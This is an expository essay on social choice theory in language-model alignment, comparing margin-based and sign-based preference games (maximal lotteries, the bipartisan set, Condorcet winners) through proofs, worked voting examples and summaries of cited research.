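The proof starts by finding the optimal policy for the game without x. This policy cannot tie with x, because its weights are odd numbers with an odd total. If x loses to it, the policy is still optimal when x returns, and since there is only one optimal policy, x is not in the bipartisan set. If x beats it, the optimal policy must change to include x. Reversing all of x's results turns a win into a loss, so x is in the set under either the original results or the reversed ones, but not both. The two are equally likely, so x is in the set with probability one half.

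By comparison, the Smith set of a large random tournament almost always contains every candidate. But random tournaments are a poor model of real electorates, which often have a Condorcet winner. When there is one, both sets contain only that winner.

Brandt and colleagues also characterise the bipartisan set by what it does when the list of responses changes. They call a selection rule stable if it has two properties. Deleting unselected responses must not change the selection, and if the rule selects the same set from two lists, it must also select that set from the combined list. No stable rule based on the majority relation selects fewer responses on average than the bipartisan set. The bipartisan set is also the only equally selective stable rule that meets three further conditions:

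- It treats near-identical responses consistently.
- A selected response stays selected if it starts winning more votes.
- If every response wins exactly half its votes, the rule selects all of them.

Brandt and colleagues admit that the last condition has less normative appeal than the others. They consider the results a strong argument for the bipartisan set if one wants consistent choices. But all the rules their theorem compares depend only on who beats whom, so it gives no reason to discard the margins. It also selects a set of responses without specifying how often to play each one.

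Other ways of using the majority relation can select quite different responses. One is the Banks set, which the political scientist Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985. A response belongs to it if it heads some list in which each response beats all those after it, and no response outside the list beats everything on it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Banks set contains only that response, as does the bipartisan set.

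Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, settled an old question by constructing a tournament with 36 alternatives in which the two sets share no member. The bipartisan set consists of the nine alternatives that the sign policy plays, each with probability 1/9, and the other 27 make up the Banks set. Each of the nine beats four of the other eight and loses to four. Each of the 27 beats four of the nine and loses to five, so it loses on average to the sign policy. None of the nine is in the Banks set, because for every list that one of them could head, some other alternative beats everything on it.

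It is not known whether a much smaller tournament would be enough, although at least 11 alternatives are necessary. Such cases may never come up in practice, but they show that deciding to count only majorities does not lead to the sign policy without a further reason to solve the game.

### Majorities as verdicts

The moral argument for signs is that a majority vote settles the question, and a larger majority gives the result no more authority. A bill that passes by one vote is as binding as one that passes unanimously. On this view, once most raters have preferred one response to another, the size of the majority should not matter.

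The idea of breaking an election into separate majority votes between pairs of candidates goes back to Condorcet. Peyre (2017), in *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie*, explains it with 100 voters and three candidates called red, blue and mauve. Forty voters put red first, 35 put blue first and 25 put mauve first, but 60 prefer mauve to red and 65 prefer mauve to blue. Mauve therefore wins both of its votes, although 75 voters think it is not the best candidate. Condorcet argued that "is mauve the best?" combines two questions, and that majorities are reliable only on elementary questions such as whether mauve is better than red.

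This argument does not really support the sign game, because Condorcet trusted majorities as evidence. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group is very probably right. Under the same assumptions, a larger majority is stronger evidence, and Condorcet treated it as such. In another of Peyre's examples, nine voters prefer A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 5 to 4, and C to A by 7 to 2. Condorcet would accept the two larger majorities, reject the narrow one for B over C, and elect C.

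Ignoring the sizes of the majorities makes sense only if voting is seen as a way to settle disagreements, whether or not it finds the truth. Peyre quotes a passage in which Condorcet attributes roughly this view to early societies, where the minority gave way for the sake of peace. Condorcet wanted something better from modern voting. The older view still seems reasonable when people choose between responses based on taste, since there may be no right answer for voting to find.

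The margin game does not follow Condorcet's reasoning either. In the nine-voter example, the rule for three-response cycles gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9. B gets the highest probability, even though Condorcet rejected its only victory as the least trustworthy of the three. So anyone who favors margins because large majorities are better evidence can't count on the margin policy to reflect that reasoning.

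A defender of signs can also ask why a win by three votes should count exactly three times as much as a win by one. Fishburn's family of games allows many other ways to weight wins by their margins. The sign game gives all wins the same weight, so there is no need to choose among them. Population-consistency is a reason to make payoffs proportional to margins, but only for people who accept that condition.

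### What one needs to know

The sign policy has a practical advantage because it needs less information. Brandl and colleagues point out that the majority relation is enough to compute it. If 97 per cent of raters prefer one response, a small sample will usually show which side has the majority, without a precise estimate of the percentage. The advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because close votes still take many raters to resolve and, in Brandl and colleagues' simulations, exact margins mattered to the margin policy only for a few crucial pairs.

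Win-or-lose results are also enough to learn the sign policy gradually. Laslier and Laslier, like Brandl and Brandt, use an urn of labelled balls, but the majority decides every comparison. At each step they draw three balls at random, compare the first two options, compare the winner with the third, and add a ball with the final winner's label. The proportions in the urn converge to the sign policy with probability one. If they draw only two balls at a time, the proportions of options outside the bipartisan set still approach zero, but the other proportions may cycle forever.

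The number of comparisons is also a problem. Peyre notes that an election with 19 candidates already involves 171 pairwise contests, and a language model can produce vastly more than 19 responses. Leaving some contests out can change the answer. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, a ties with c, and b ties with d. Only the vote between a and d is missing. If a wins it, every optimal policy uses only a and c. If d wins it, playing all four equally often is optimal. Brill and colleagues prove that when many votes are missing, it is computationally hard to decide whether a given response could still belong to the bipartisan set, or whether it must, even when ties are impossible.

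The sign policy depends only on which option wins each majority vote, so it can change only if a majority switches sides. Support for a over b could rise from 51 to 97 per cent without affecting the policy. This is attractive if the exact percentages depend on accidents such as who happened to rate that week. But when a vote is very close, a few raters can change the policy abruptly.

### Peyre, Hoang and randomized Condorcet voting

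Rémi Peyre and Lê Nguyên Hoang have done the most to promote the sign policy as a practical voting method. According to Brandl and colleagues, they popularised it in France as the *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé* (randomised Condorcet vote). Peyre wrote about it for a general audience, and Hoang made two popular YouTube videos about it. People can also hold votes with the method on a French website, votation.ovh.

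*The randomized Condorcet voting system* (2014), a working paper, presents the method as a natural extension of Condorcet's ideas. Hoang's 2017 article makes the same case and credits Peyre with sketching the proof that, when there is a Condorcet winner, voters who share a ranking cannot gain by misreporting it. The article ends by "emphatically advocating its use in practice". Hoang also agrees with Felsenthal and Machover's earlier suggestion that Condorcet would have endorsed the method enthusiastically, though this is hard to reconcile with Condorcet's own use of larger majorities to break cycles.

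Some of the support that Hoang cites is for the margin policy. Hoang credits Brandl, Brandt and Seedig with showing that the randomized Condorcet system is the only one that satisfies two consistency axioms, but those axioms are population-consistency and composition-consistency, and the sign policy violates the first. Hoang also welcomes the method's appearance on the voting website Pnyx, but according to Brandl and colleagues, Pnyx uses margins. A footnote in Hoang's article notes that some of the earlier papers take margins into account. The article still makes a good case for randomising when there is no Condorcet winner, but much of that case applies equally to both games.

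### Narrow wins and landslides

The main objection to the sign game is that it treats a 51 per cent majority and a 97 per cent majority alike. Brandl and colleagues describe a cycle in which the sign policy plays b one third of the time even though 97 of 100 voters prefer a to b. They concede that equal probabilities may be easier to implement and more acceptable to the public.

Defenders can reply that the size of majorities often makes no difference in the margin game either. If one response beats each of the others by 51 to 49, both games give it all the probability, just as they would if it won every vote by 97 to 3. The objection to ignoring 49 per cent of the raters therefore applies to both games, and perhaps to majority rule itself.

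Supporters of margins can reasonably reply that choosing a Condorcet winner respects every majority that concerns it, but choosing any response in a cycle goes against some majority. It then seems better to go against 51 per cent of the raters than against 97 per cent.

The defenders' other reply is that the policy needs b to counter c. In the cycle, b beats c and c beats a, so a policy that never played b would include nothing that beats c. This explains why the policy should sometimes play b, but not why it should do so as often as a third of the time. That frequency follows only if losing a vote by a landslide is no worse than losing it narrowly, which the critics deny.

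## The case that the choice matters little

Both policies choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and both randomise when every response loses some majority vote. If there are no ties, neither plays a response from outside the Smith set. Many other payoffs lead to policies with the same properties, so the developer's choice of payoff may matter little. It may also be rare for the two policies to differ.

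### One family of games

Each game in Fishburn's family applies a function τ to the majority margins, counted in raters. τ must be odd, so that a win and a loss by the same number of raters have opposite payoffs of equal size, and monotone, so that a larger win never has a smaller payoff. If τ leaves the margins unchanged, the game is the margin game, and if τ keeps only their signs, it is the sign game. A steeper τ gives more weight to large majorities.

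Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a wider family of games in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, where a function Ψ turns each preference probability into a payoff. Ψ need not be monotone, and the gain from a win need not equal the loss from the corresponding defeat. The game may therefore be asymmetric, so they take the first player's optimal strategy as the policy to train.

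With Ψ(t) = t, this is the margin game. Another natural choice is the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), which connects the game to ordinary reward-based training. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response y has a score r(y) and P(y over y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))). The log-odds are then r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's choice of y' subtracts the same amount whatever the first player does, so the first player should maximise r(y).

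In the five-rater example, a beats b and c beats a by 3 votes to 2, while b beats c by 4 to 1. The rule for three-response cycles gives the optimal policy for any odd payoff function:

| Payoff function | Payoff for a 3–2 win | Payoff for a 4–1 win | Probabilities of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Margin in raters | 1 | 3 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.39 | 63%, 18%, 18% |
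| Cube of the margin | 1 | 27 | 93%, 3%, 3% |

### What these payoffs have in common

Shi and colleagues ask which functions Ψ guarantee three properties, assuming that no two different responses tie. Adding a constant to every payoff leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so we can let a tie pay zero. Their conditions are then:

| Property of the policy | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one | Every loss pays less than 0, and every win pays at least 0 |
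| Also mixes if there is no Condorcet winner | Every loss pays less than 0, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is at least 0 |
| Stays within the Smith set | Every loss pays less than 0, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is exactly 0 |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, though the last two results assume that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

The earlier argument that both games select a Condorcet winner also proves the first result, because it requires only that losses have negative payoffs and wins have nonnegative ones. Games with only two responses show that no weaker condition works. The condition is loose enough to include a game in which every loss has a payoff of −1 and every win has a payoff of 0, so that game still selects the Condorcet winner.

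If the opponent has settled on some mixture of responses, the first player can copy it. Two draws from the same mixture are as likely to produce y against y' as y' against y, so the copy earns at least zero on average, provided that each win adds at least as much as the corresponding loss subtracts. An optimal policy must therefore guarantee at least zero. If there is no Condorcet winner, no single response can do this, because some other response beats it, so the optimal policy must mix responses.

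If the penalty for losing exceeds the reward for winning, the optimal policy can be to play a response that loses every vote. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −4. A fourth response, d, loses narrowly to all three, scoring −0.1 each time. Against an equal mixture of a, b and c, any response in the cycle averages (0 + 1 − 4)/3 = −1, while d averages −0.1. The first player should always play d. Shi and colleagues use a game of this form to prove that the condition is necessary.

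The opposite imbalance can also take the policy outside the Smith set. Suppose there are two cycles of three responses, and every response in the upper cycle narrowly beats every response in the lower one. A win scores 4 and a loss scores −1 within a cycle, while the scores between cycles are 0.1 and −0.1. If both players mix evenly over the same cycle, the first player averages (0 + 4 − 1)/3, or 1. The first player therefore wants to be in the same cycle as the opponent, and the opponent wants to be in the other one. So both mix between the cycles, and the first player plays the lower cycle 45 per cent of the time.

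When wins and losses balance exactly, the game is symmetric and its value is zero. Suppose a policy gives some probability to responses inside the Smith set and some to responses outside it. An opponent can drop the outside responses and play the rest in the same proportions as the policy. Against this opponent, the policy's responses from inside the set break even on average and its other responses lose, so its expected payoff is below zero and it is not optimal. A policy entirely outside the Smith set does even worse, since it loses to every member of the set.

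The identity and the log-odds meet all of these conditions, although the log-odds are infinite when raters are unanimous. The sign function jumps at 1/2, so the two results that assume continuity do not cover it. Shi and colleagues cover it in a separate example, which shows that any function with one payoff for all losses, a higher payoff for a tie and a still higher one for all wins has all three properties. The payoffs for wins and losses need not be equal and opposite. In the game where d was optimal, it was optimal only because narrow losses carried a small penalty, whereas these functions penalize narrow and heavy losses equally.

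Shi and colleagues see these results as evidence that preference games are robust. A learned preference model only approximates people's preferences, but if it gets every majority right and scores a response against itself as a tie, the policy still chooses the Condorcet winner. But the policy may not stay within the Smith set if the model's scores for A against B and for B against A do not sum to 1.

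The shared properties don't determine how often to play each response in the Smith set. In the five-rater example, all three responses belong to that set, and the probability of playing a ranges from 33 to 93 per cent across the payoffs in the table. A perverse function that assigned 3 to a 3–2 win and 1 to a 4–1 win would also have all three properties, and the probability of playing a would then be one in seven. So the theorems are good evidence that the choice of payoffs won't lead to a terrible response when a much better one is available, but they don't show that the choice is unimportant within a cycle.

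### No choice of payoffs reproduces a target distribution

A developer might instead want the policy to match how opinion is divided. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two responses, the model would give that response 51 per cent of the time. With more responses and Bradley–Terry preferences, each response's probability would be proportional to exp(r(y)). Shi and colleagues call this preference matching.

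Neither the margin game nor the sign game can achieve it. Under the Bradley–Terry model without ties, the response with the highest score is a Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner of each game always plays it.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural restrictions, no other payoffs make every possible target the unique solution of its game either. The payoff for two different responses must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and the payoff for a response against itself must be a constant. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of responses.

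The proof uses the fact that a unique solution that uses every response must have the same expected payoff against each of them. If a little target probability shifts from one response to another, the expected payoffs against any two of the remaining responses must change equally. With five or more responses, this is possible only if f(u) is a combination of a constant, log u and 1/u. The equal-payoff condition rules out the log u term, and it also rules out the 1/u term unless the payoff for a response against itself depends on the number of responses. That leaves only a constant payoff, which makes every policy optimal.

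The target can be reached if the payoffs can depend on the number of responses, n. In one design, the first player's payoff is n − 1 when both players give the same response. Otherwise, it is minus the target probability of the opponent's response, divided by the target probability of the first player's response. But for a language model, n is unknown and enormous. A developer who wants proportional output therefore has to change the method, since choosing between margins and signs will not help.

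### How often the policies differ in simulations

Brandl and colleagues simulated elections with 5, 11 or 21 alternatives and 5, 51 or 501 voters, drawing 100,000 preference profiles for each combination. A preference profile lists every voter's ranking. They used a model called impartial anonymous culture, which treats every way of dividing the voters among the possible rankings as equally likely. The number of voters was odd and nobody was indifferent, so each policy randomised exactly when there was no Condorcet winner. With 501 voters, the results were:

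| Alternatives | Condorcet winner exists | Sign policy uses three | Margin policy uses three | Sign policy uses five or more | Margin policy uses five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.2% | 24.2% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 11 | 48.3% | 39.7% | 43.9% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 30.9% | 37.6% | 47.8% | 31.4% | 21.3% |

Condorcet winners were somewhat more common with only five voters, at 80, 58 and 42 per cent for 5, 11 and 21 alternatives.

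These figures give some support to the view that the choice matters little. With 21 alternatives and 501 voters, the sign policy used 3.18 alternatives on average and the margin policy 2.87. Dutta and Laslier constructed a case in which the two policies share no alternatives, but Brandl and colleagues found only a handful of such cases in millions of profiles.

Brandl and colleagues also report that the two supports almost always coincide, largely because Condorcet winners are common. This claim fits the results for 5 alternatives better than those for 21. In the last row of the table, the margin policy uses exactly three alternatives about 10 percentage points more often than the sign policy, so the supports must differ in at least 10 per cent of all profiles, or about 15 per cent of those without a Condorcet winner.

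The two policies usually assign different probabilities even when they have the same support. In a three-way cycle, for example, they are identical only if all three margins are equal, which is unusual with 501 voters. The policies therefore probably differ in most profiles without a Condorcet winner. These make up about a quarter of all profiles with 5 alternatives and more than two thirds with 21.

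Brandl and colleagues used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly each policy spreads its probability. On their scale, a policy that always plays one alternative scores 0 and a uniform policy over all alternatives scores 1. In the five-rater example, the sign policy scores 1 and the margin policy about 0.87. In the cycle with two 51–49 majorities and one of 97–3, the margin policy scores only about 0.18, while the sign policy still scores 1. In the simulations, the margin policy was considerably less random on average. Both the entropy gap and the average distance between the two policies grew with the number of alternatives and voters.

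Brandl and colleagues regard their figures as upper bounds for real elections, because models of this kind produce Condorcet winners too rarely. They cite William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley's review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles without a winner can occur but are probably not widespread. With a short list of candidates, then, the choice between margins and signs probably matters little most of the time.

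### From short lists to language models

A language model can give far more than 21 responses to most prompts, and the simulations suggest that longer lists produce more disagreement. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the number of responses grows while the number of raters stays fixed.

A cycle among some of the responses does not imply that there is no Condorcet winner. In one example, three responses beat each other in a circle, with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, but a fourth response beats all three, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. The cycle rules out a reward model, but the choice between margins and signs makes no difference, because both policies always play the fourth response. If there are no ties, the absence of a Condorcet winner does imply a cycle.

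With three responses and no ties, the two conditions are the same. Liu and colleagues sampled the shares of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings and found a cycle about 6 per cent of the time. For longer lists, they assumed that raters rank the responses independently according to the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and a rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, however many responses there are.

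With at least three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for three raters and n^(−2/3) for five. For large panels, the rate is close to 1/n. With three raters, a hundred times as many responses would make a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely. The probability of a Condorcet winner still approaches zero if a minority of the raters hold arbitrary preferences.

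Language models may often face prompts that have a Condorcet winner in the population, even when a panel of raters finds none. Under the Luce model, a random rater prefers one response to another with a probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If all the weights differ, the response with the largest weight beats every other in the population, and there are no cycles. Cycles appear in the panel because a few raters are a noisy sample. When the list of responses is long enough, at least one will almost certainly, by luck, win a panel majority against the response with the largest weight. For any fixed list, a large enough panel would almost certainly reveal the Condorcet winner. A cycle in the population requires something the Luce model leaves out, such as groups of people with systematically different rankings.

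The bounds on the weights also matter because they keep every new response competitive. Most text a language model could produce is nonsense that nearly everyone would rank last, and adding more of it does not dislodge a Condorcet winner. Many other responses are close paraphrases of each other. Cycles among these may well be common, but users will hardly notice which wording they get.

The number of distinct responses that could compete for first place therefore matters more than the number of possible responses. A factual question may have only one or two such responses, but a request for advice or a poem may have many. In that case, the results for 21 alternatives could understate how often the two policies differ.

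### Evidence from real preferences

The evidence from elections may not carry over to other uses of these games. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) use the margin game to rank AI agents, with tasks or individual contests in place of voters. They say that in practice many preference profiles have no Condorcet winner, and they cite evidence of non-transitive results among Go programs and human chess players. But contests between players can be cyclic because one style of play counters another, and that mechanism differs from disagreement among raters about text.

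OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which is closer to the case at hand, contains 1,399 preference profiles, each with four responses and about 17 raters on average. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) reports that in 1,320 of these profiles, the responses cannot be split into an upper and a lower group such that no rater prefers a lower response to an upper one. So raters nearly always disagree to some extent, but their majorities need not form cycles. If CoVal's raters behaved like the simulated voters, the simulation results for three and five alternatives suggest that four responses would have a Condorcet winner between 75 and 94 per cent of the time.

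Holliday and colleagues also tested how much a single rater could affect two training methods, Nash learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Depending on the settings, one rater could change some response's probability by at least 0.01 in 13 to 332 of the profiles, so in at least three quarters of them no single rater had that much influence. Clear Condorcet winners would produce this stability, but so would a penalty for departing from a reference policy that already strongly favours one response, as some of the reference policies did. Four responses per prompt are also too few to show how often cycles arise among all the responses a model might plausibly give.

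## How the target policy differs when preferences form a cycle

The choice between margins and signs determines what the model should do when preferences form a cycle, however rarely that happens. With three responses, the two policies mix the same responses and can differ only in the proportions, but with six, they can have no response in common.

### A landslide that helps the third response

In the example from Brandl and colleagues where 97 of 100 raters prefer a to b, 49 raters rank the responses c > a > b, 48 rank them a > b > c, and 3 rank them b > c > a.

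| Comparison | Raters for and against | Margin in raters |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 97 to 3 | 94 |
| b over c | 51 to 49 | 2 |
| c over a | 52 to 48 | 4 |

By the rule for three-response cycles, the sign policy plays each response a third of the time, while the margin policy plays *a* 2 per cent of the time, *b* 4 per cent and *c* 94 per cent.

The large margin of a over b gives c most of the probability, because b is the only response that beats c and a few draws of a offset the losses to b. Against an opponent who always plays b, each draw of c loses 2 and each draw of a gains 94, so one draw of a makes up for 47 draws of c. Against an opponent who always plays c, each draw of a loses 4 and each draw of b gains 2, so two draws of b make up for one draw of a. The policy therefore draws a, b and c in the proportions 1 : 2 : 47.

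Under the margin policy, a response can lose nearly all its probability because more raters come to prefer it to a rival. Suppose that 46 of the 49 raters who rank c first had ranked b second and a last. Then a would beat b by only 51 to 49, the other two votes would stay the same, and the margin policy would play a and c a quarter of the time each and b half the time. If those 46 raters then move a up to second place, giving a its landslide over b, the probability of c rises from 25 to 94 per cent and the probability of a falls from 25 to 2 per cent.

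Dutta and Laslier (1999), in *Comparison functions and choice correspondences*, prove that a response in the essential set stays there when its margins improve. That holds for *a* here, but the theorem does not guarantee that the response's probability won't fall. The sign policy chooses *a* with probability 1/3 both before and after the change. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate a similar sensitivity in comparisons of language models, where the maximal lottery can differ between two similar populations even though the majority favors the same model in every pair.

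In this example, the margin policy's treatment of b is clearly easier to defend than the sign policy's. Against the sign policy, an opponent who always plays a would win a random rater's vote 65 per cent of the time. According to Brandl and colleagues, no reasonable deterministic rule would choose b.

The margin policy's treatment of a is harder to defend. It plays c 47 times as often as a, although only 3 raters rank a last and 48 rank c last. The Borda rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, would choose a, which gets 145 points to c's 101 and b's 54.

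Supporters of the margin policy can reply that c comes closest to being a Condorcet winner, since its only defeat is by 2 votes and a's is by 4. Most other well-known voting rules also choose c, including plurality and all the runoff rules. But c is only one rater closer than a, which is weak support for a ratio of 47 to 1. If two raters changed their minds about b and c, c would be a Condorcet winner, and if three changed their minds about a and c, a would be one.

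The justification for the margin policy is that only its mixture of all three responses scores at least 50 per cent against every opponent. A model that always gave a would lose to c by 52 to 48, and one that always gave c would lose to b by 51 to 49. A developer who would accept 48 per cent against the worst opponent could always give a. The mixture raises that figure by two percentage points, but it rarely gives a.

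### Two policies with no response in common

If we compare the two policies for the 100 raters directly, they tie. The margin policy breaks even in margins against each of the three responses, and therefore against any mixture of them, including the sign policy. In the same way, the sign policy breaks even in majority votes against the margin policy. A larger example can force a disagreement. Take six responses, x1, x2, x3, y1, y2 and y3, with these preferences:

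- x1 beats x2, x2 beats x3 and x3 beats x1, each with 55 per cent of raters.
- y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, also with 55 per cent.
- Each x beats the y of the same number with 75 per cent.
- Each y beats the two x's with other numbers with 55 per cent.

The sign policy plays each of the three y's with probability 1/3. Against any one of the y's, it wins, loses and ties with probability 1/3 each, for an average of 0. Against x1, it wins with y2 and y3 and loses with y1, for an average of +1/3. It also averages +1/3 against x2 and x3. So no opponent beats it on average, and because no vote is tied, it is the only solution.

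The margin policy plays each of the three x's with probability 1/3. It breaks even against any x. Against y1, it gains 0.5 with x1 and loses 0.1 with each of x2 and x3, for an average gain of 0.1. The average is the same against y2 and y3. This solution is also unique. Every response in an optimal mixture must break even against every optimal policy. The y's lose to this one, so they are ruled out, and only equal probabilities balance the cycle of x's.

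Twenty raters with consistent rankings can produce these percentages. Suppose one rater's ranking is x1, y1, x2, y2, x3, y3 and another's is x3, y3, x2, y2, x1, y1. They agree that each x beats the y of the same number and disagree on every other comparison. Five pairs of raters with these rankings give each of the three agreed comparisons a margin of 10. The other twelve comparisons split into four groups of three, with no response appearing twice in a group. For each group, one more pair of raters, built in the same way, gives its comparisons a margin of 2. A final pair with opposite rankings brings the total to twenty without changing the margins, so the votes are 15 to 5 and 11 to 9, as required.

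Drawing one response from each policy gives nine equally likely pairings of an x from the margin policy with a y from the sign policy. In the three pairings whose numbers match, 75 per cent of raters prefer the x. In the other six, 45 per cent do. A random rater therefore prefers the margin policy's response 55 per cent of the time, but a majority of raters prefers the sign policy's response in six of the nine pairings.

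If these were two parties choosing platforms, the party with the x platforms would get 55 per cent of the vote on average but lose two elections out of three. Both parties could be satisfied with this result if the first cared about its share of the vote and the second about winning office.

The margin policy's choice looks especially strange if only majorities count, because every response it uses seems to have a superior substitute. Response y3 covers x1, since it beats x1 and both of the responses that x1 beats, x2 and y1. Similarly, y1 covers x2 and y2 covers x3. The defence of the policy is that x1 beats y1 with 75 per cent, while y3 beats y1 with only 55 per cent.

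Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton published an example in 1994 in which the two policies use entirely different responses. Brandl and colleagues credit Dutta and Laslier with showing that this can happen, but Dutta and Laslier refer to the 1994 example. Its table of margins, which De Donder and colleagues reprint, follows much the same pattern as the construction above. Each response in one cycle beats two of those in the other by a single vote and loses to the third by nine votes. De Donder and colleagues also show that every response the margin policy uses in this example is covered.

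In Dutta and Laslier's own six-response example, the essential set switches from one group of three responses to the other when an adjustable payoff passes 2. The construction with the x's and y's has a similar threshold. If each x beats the y of the same number with less than 60 per cent, the margin policy plays only y's, as the sign policy does. Above 60 per cent it plays only x's, and at exactly 60 per cent it can play either. A shift from 59 to 61 per cent in three comparisons therefore replaces every response the model might give, although the majority winner of each comparison stays the same.

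The order of the majorities by size also stays the same, since 59 and 61 are both more than 55. Dutta and Laslier conclude that the essential set is not ordinal, which means that finding it requires knowing how much larger some majorities are than others, not just which are larger.

### Each policy wins by its own standard

Each policy wins or ties against every other policy by its own standard, whether that is majority margins or majority signs. Comparing the two directly therefore cannot show that either is better by both standards.

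Dutta and Laslier note that a response belongs to the essential set exactly when it breaks even against every margin policy. Suppose each game has only one solution. Then random raters favour the margin policy if the sign policy ever plays a response outside the essential set, and otherwise the two tie. By the same reasoning, majorities favour the sign policy if the margin policy ever plays a response outside the bipartisan set. Random raters and majorities therefore favour different policies whenever each policy uses at least one response that the other does not. This does not require disjoint supports, which Brandl and colleagues almost never found in their simulations.

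When both policies use the same responses, comparing them directly shows no difference, however different their probabilities are. They differ only in how they do against other opponents. The sign policy wins over an average of just 35 of the 100 raters against an opponent who always plays a. The margin policy loses the majority vote 94 per cent of the time against an opponent who always plays b, though each loss is by 51 to 49.

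### What mixing means to someone who sees one response

Both guarantees are averages, but a user who asks one question sees one response, and in a cycle a majority would always have preferred another. Of the 100 raters, 52 prefer c to a, 97 prefer a to b, and 51 prefer b to c. Averaged over each policy's draws, the majority that prefers another response to the one given is 67 per cent under the sign policy and 53 per cent under the margin policy. In the six-response example, the figures are 75 and 55 per cent respectively.

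By this measure, margins do better than signs in both examples, but mixing does not help. A model that always gave c to the 100 raters would face an opposing majority of only 51 per cent. Mixing protects against a rival policy that an opponent has chosen in advance, but does not make the response a rater sees any less objectionable.

Asking repeatedly does not necessarily help either. A user who ranks a first, b second and c last gets c 94 per cent of the time under the margin policy and a third of the time under the sign policy. The margin policy's guarantee applies to a rater drawn at random, but this user has the same preferences every time.

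In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues expect choosing by lottery to be very controversial in a presidential election, but more acceptable to coworkers who pick a lunch place every day or to listeners of an internet radio station. When the choice is repeated, the results average out. In a single decision, risk-averse voters may prefer a sure outcome even to a lottery that they would like better on average.

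For a developer whose language model answers the same question for many people, the policy divides the answers among them, and 94 per cent get c under the margin policy. For a user who asks once, the policy is a lottery. If the developer configures the model to always return its most probable response, the margin policy always gives c, but the sign policy has no single most probable response.

Brandl and colleagues also defend randomising as a way to break ties. If half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, no deterministic choice is fair, and Condorcet regarded any situation without a pairwise winner as a kind of tie. This argument seems to fit the sign policy better, because people usually break ties with equal chances, and the margin policy, which plays c 94 per cent of the time, looks more like a decision for c. But the argument is strongest when the voters' preferences are symmetric,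 as in a balanced cycle, and in that case the two policies are the same.

### Drawing several responses

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that draws k responses independently from one policy and lets the user choose among them. The model succeeds if the user likes at least one of them as much as a rival model's single response. With one draw, the margin policy has its usual guarantee of succeeding with probability at least one half.

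The margin policy's success rate need not improve as the number of draws, k, grows. Cai and Zheng consider two responses, where slightly more than half of the raters prefer the first. The margin policy always plays the first response, so all k draws are identical, and its success rate against a rival who gives the second response stays just above one half for any k. There is no cycle, and the first response is a Condorcet winner, so the sign policy is the same and has the same problem. Someone who counts only majorities might not see a problem, because the first response already wins the vote.

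When preferences form a cycle, both policies can still exclude a response that nearly half the raters rank first. Suppose 49 of 100 raters rank d first and the other 51 rank it last, while a, b and c form a majority cycle. Then d loses to each of the others by 51 to 49 and lies outside the Smith set, so neither policy ever plays it. If a rival model offers d, the 49 raters will prefer it to everything this model produces, even in a thousand draws.

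When the cycle contains all the responses, extra draws help, and they can help the sign policy much more. With the first example's 100 raters and five draws, the sign policy succeeds about 93 per cent of the time against the worst rival, which always plays a, while the margin policy succeeds about 57 per cent of the time. The margin policy's five draws are all c in nearly three quarters of cases. The sign policy does better here because it spreads its probability evenly, although the sign game does not reward variety for its own sake.

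The cycle is less of an obstacle if the model can show two responses. Cai and Zheng mention a Condorcet winning set, which is a group of options such that no majority prefers another option to every member of the group. In the 100-rater example, any two responses form such a set. The best pair is a and c, because only 3 raters prefer b to both. Two independent draws produce this pair 22 per cent of the time under the sign policy and about 4 per cent under the margin policy.

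Cai and Zheng change the game to one with k + 1 players. Each player draws one response, and a player wins if a random rater strictly prefers that player's response to all k of the others. In a symmetric equilibrium, every player uses the same policy. At most one of the k + 1 responses can be the rater's strict favourite, and each player is equally likely to have drawn it, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by switching, so no rival policy can beat k draws from the equilibrium policy with probability above 1/(k + 1). The k draws therefore succeed with probability at least k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two draws and five sixths for five. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee a higher rate for every population.

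For example, suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the first of two responses. The margin and sign policies always play the first response, so they fail with the other 40 per cent of raters if a rival offers the second. In the game for two draws, the equilibrium policy plays the first response about 55 per cent of the time, and two draws from it succeed about 88 per cent of the time against either response.

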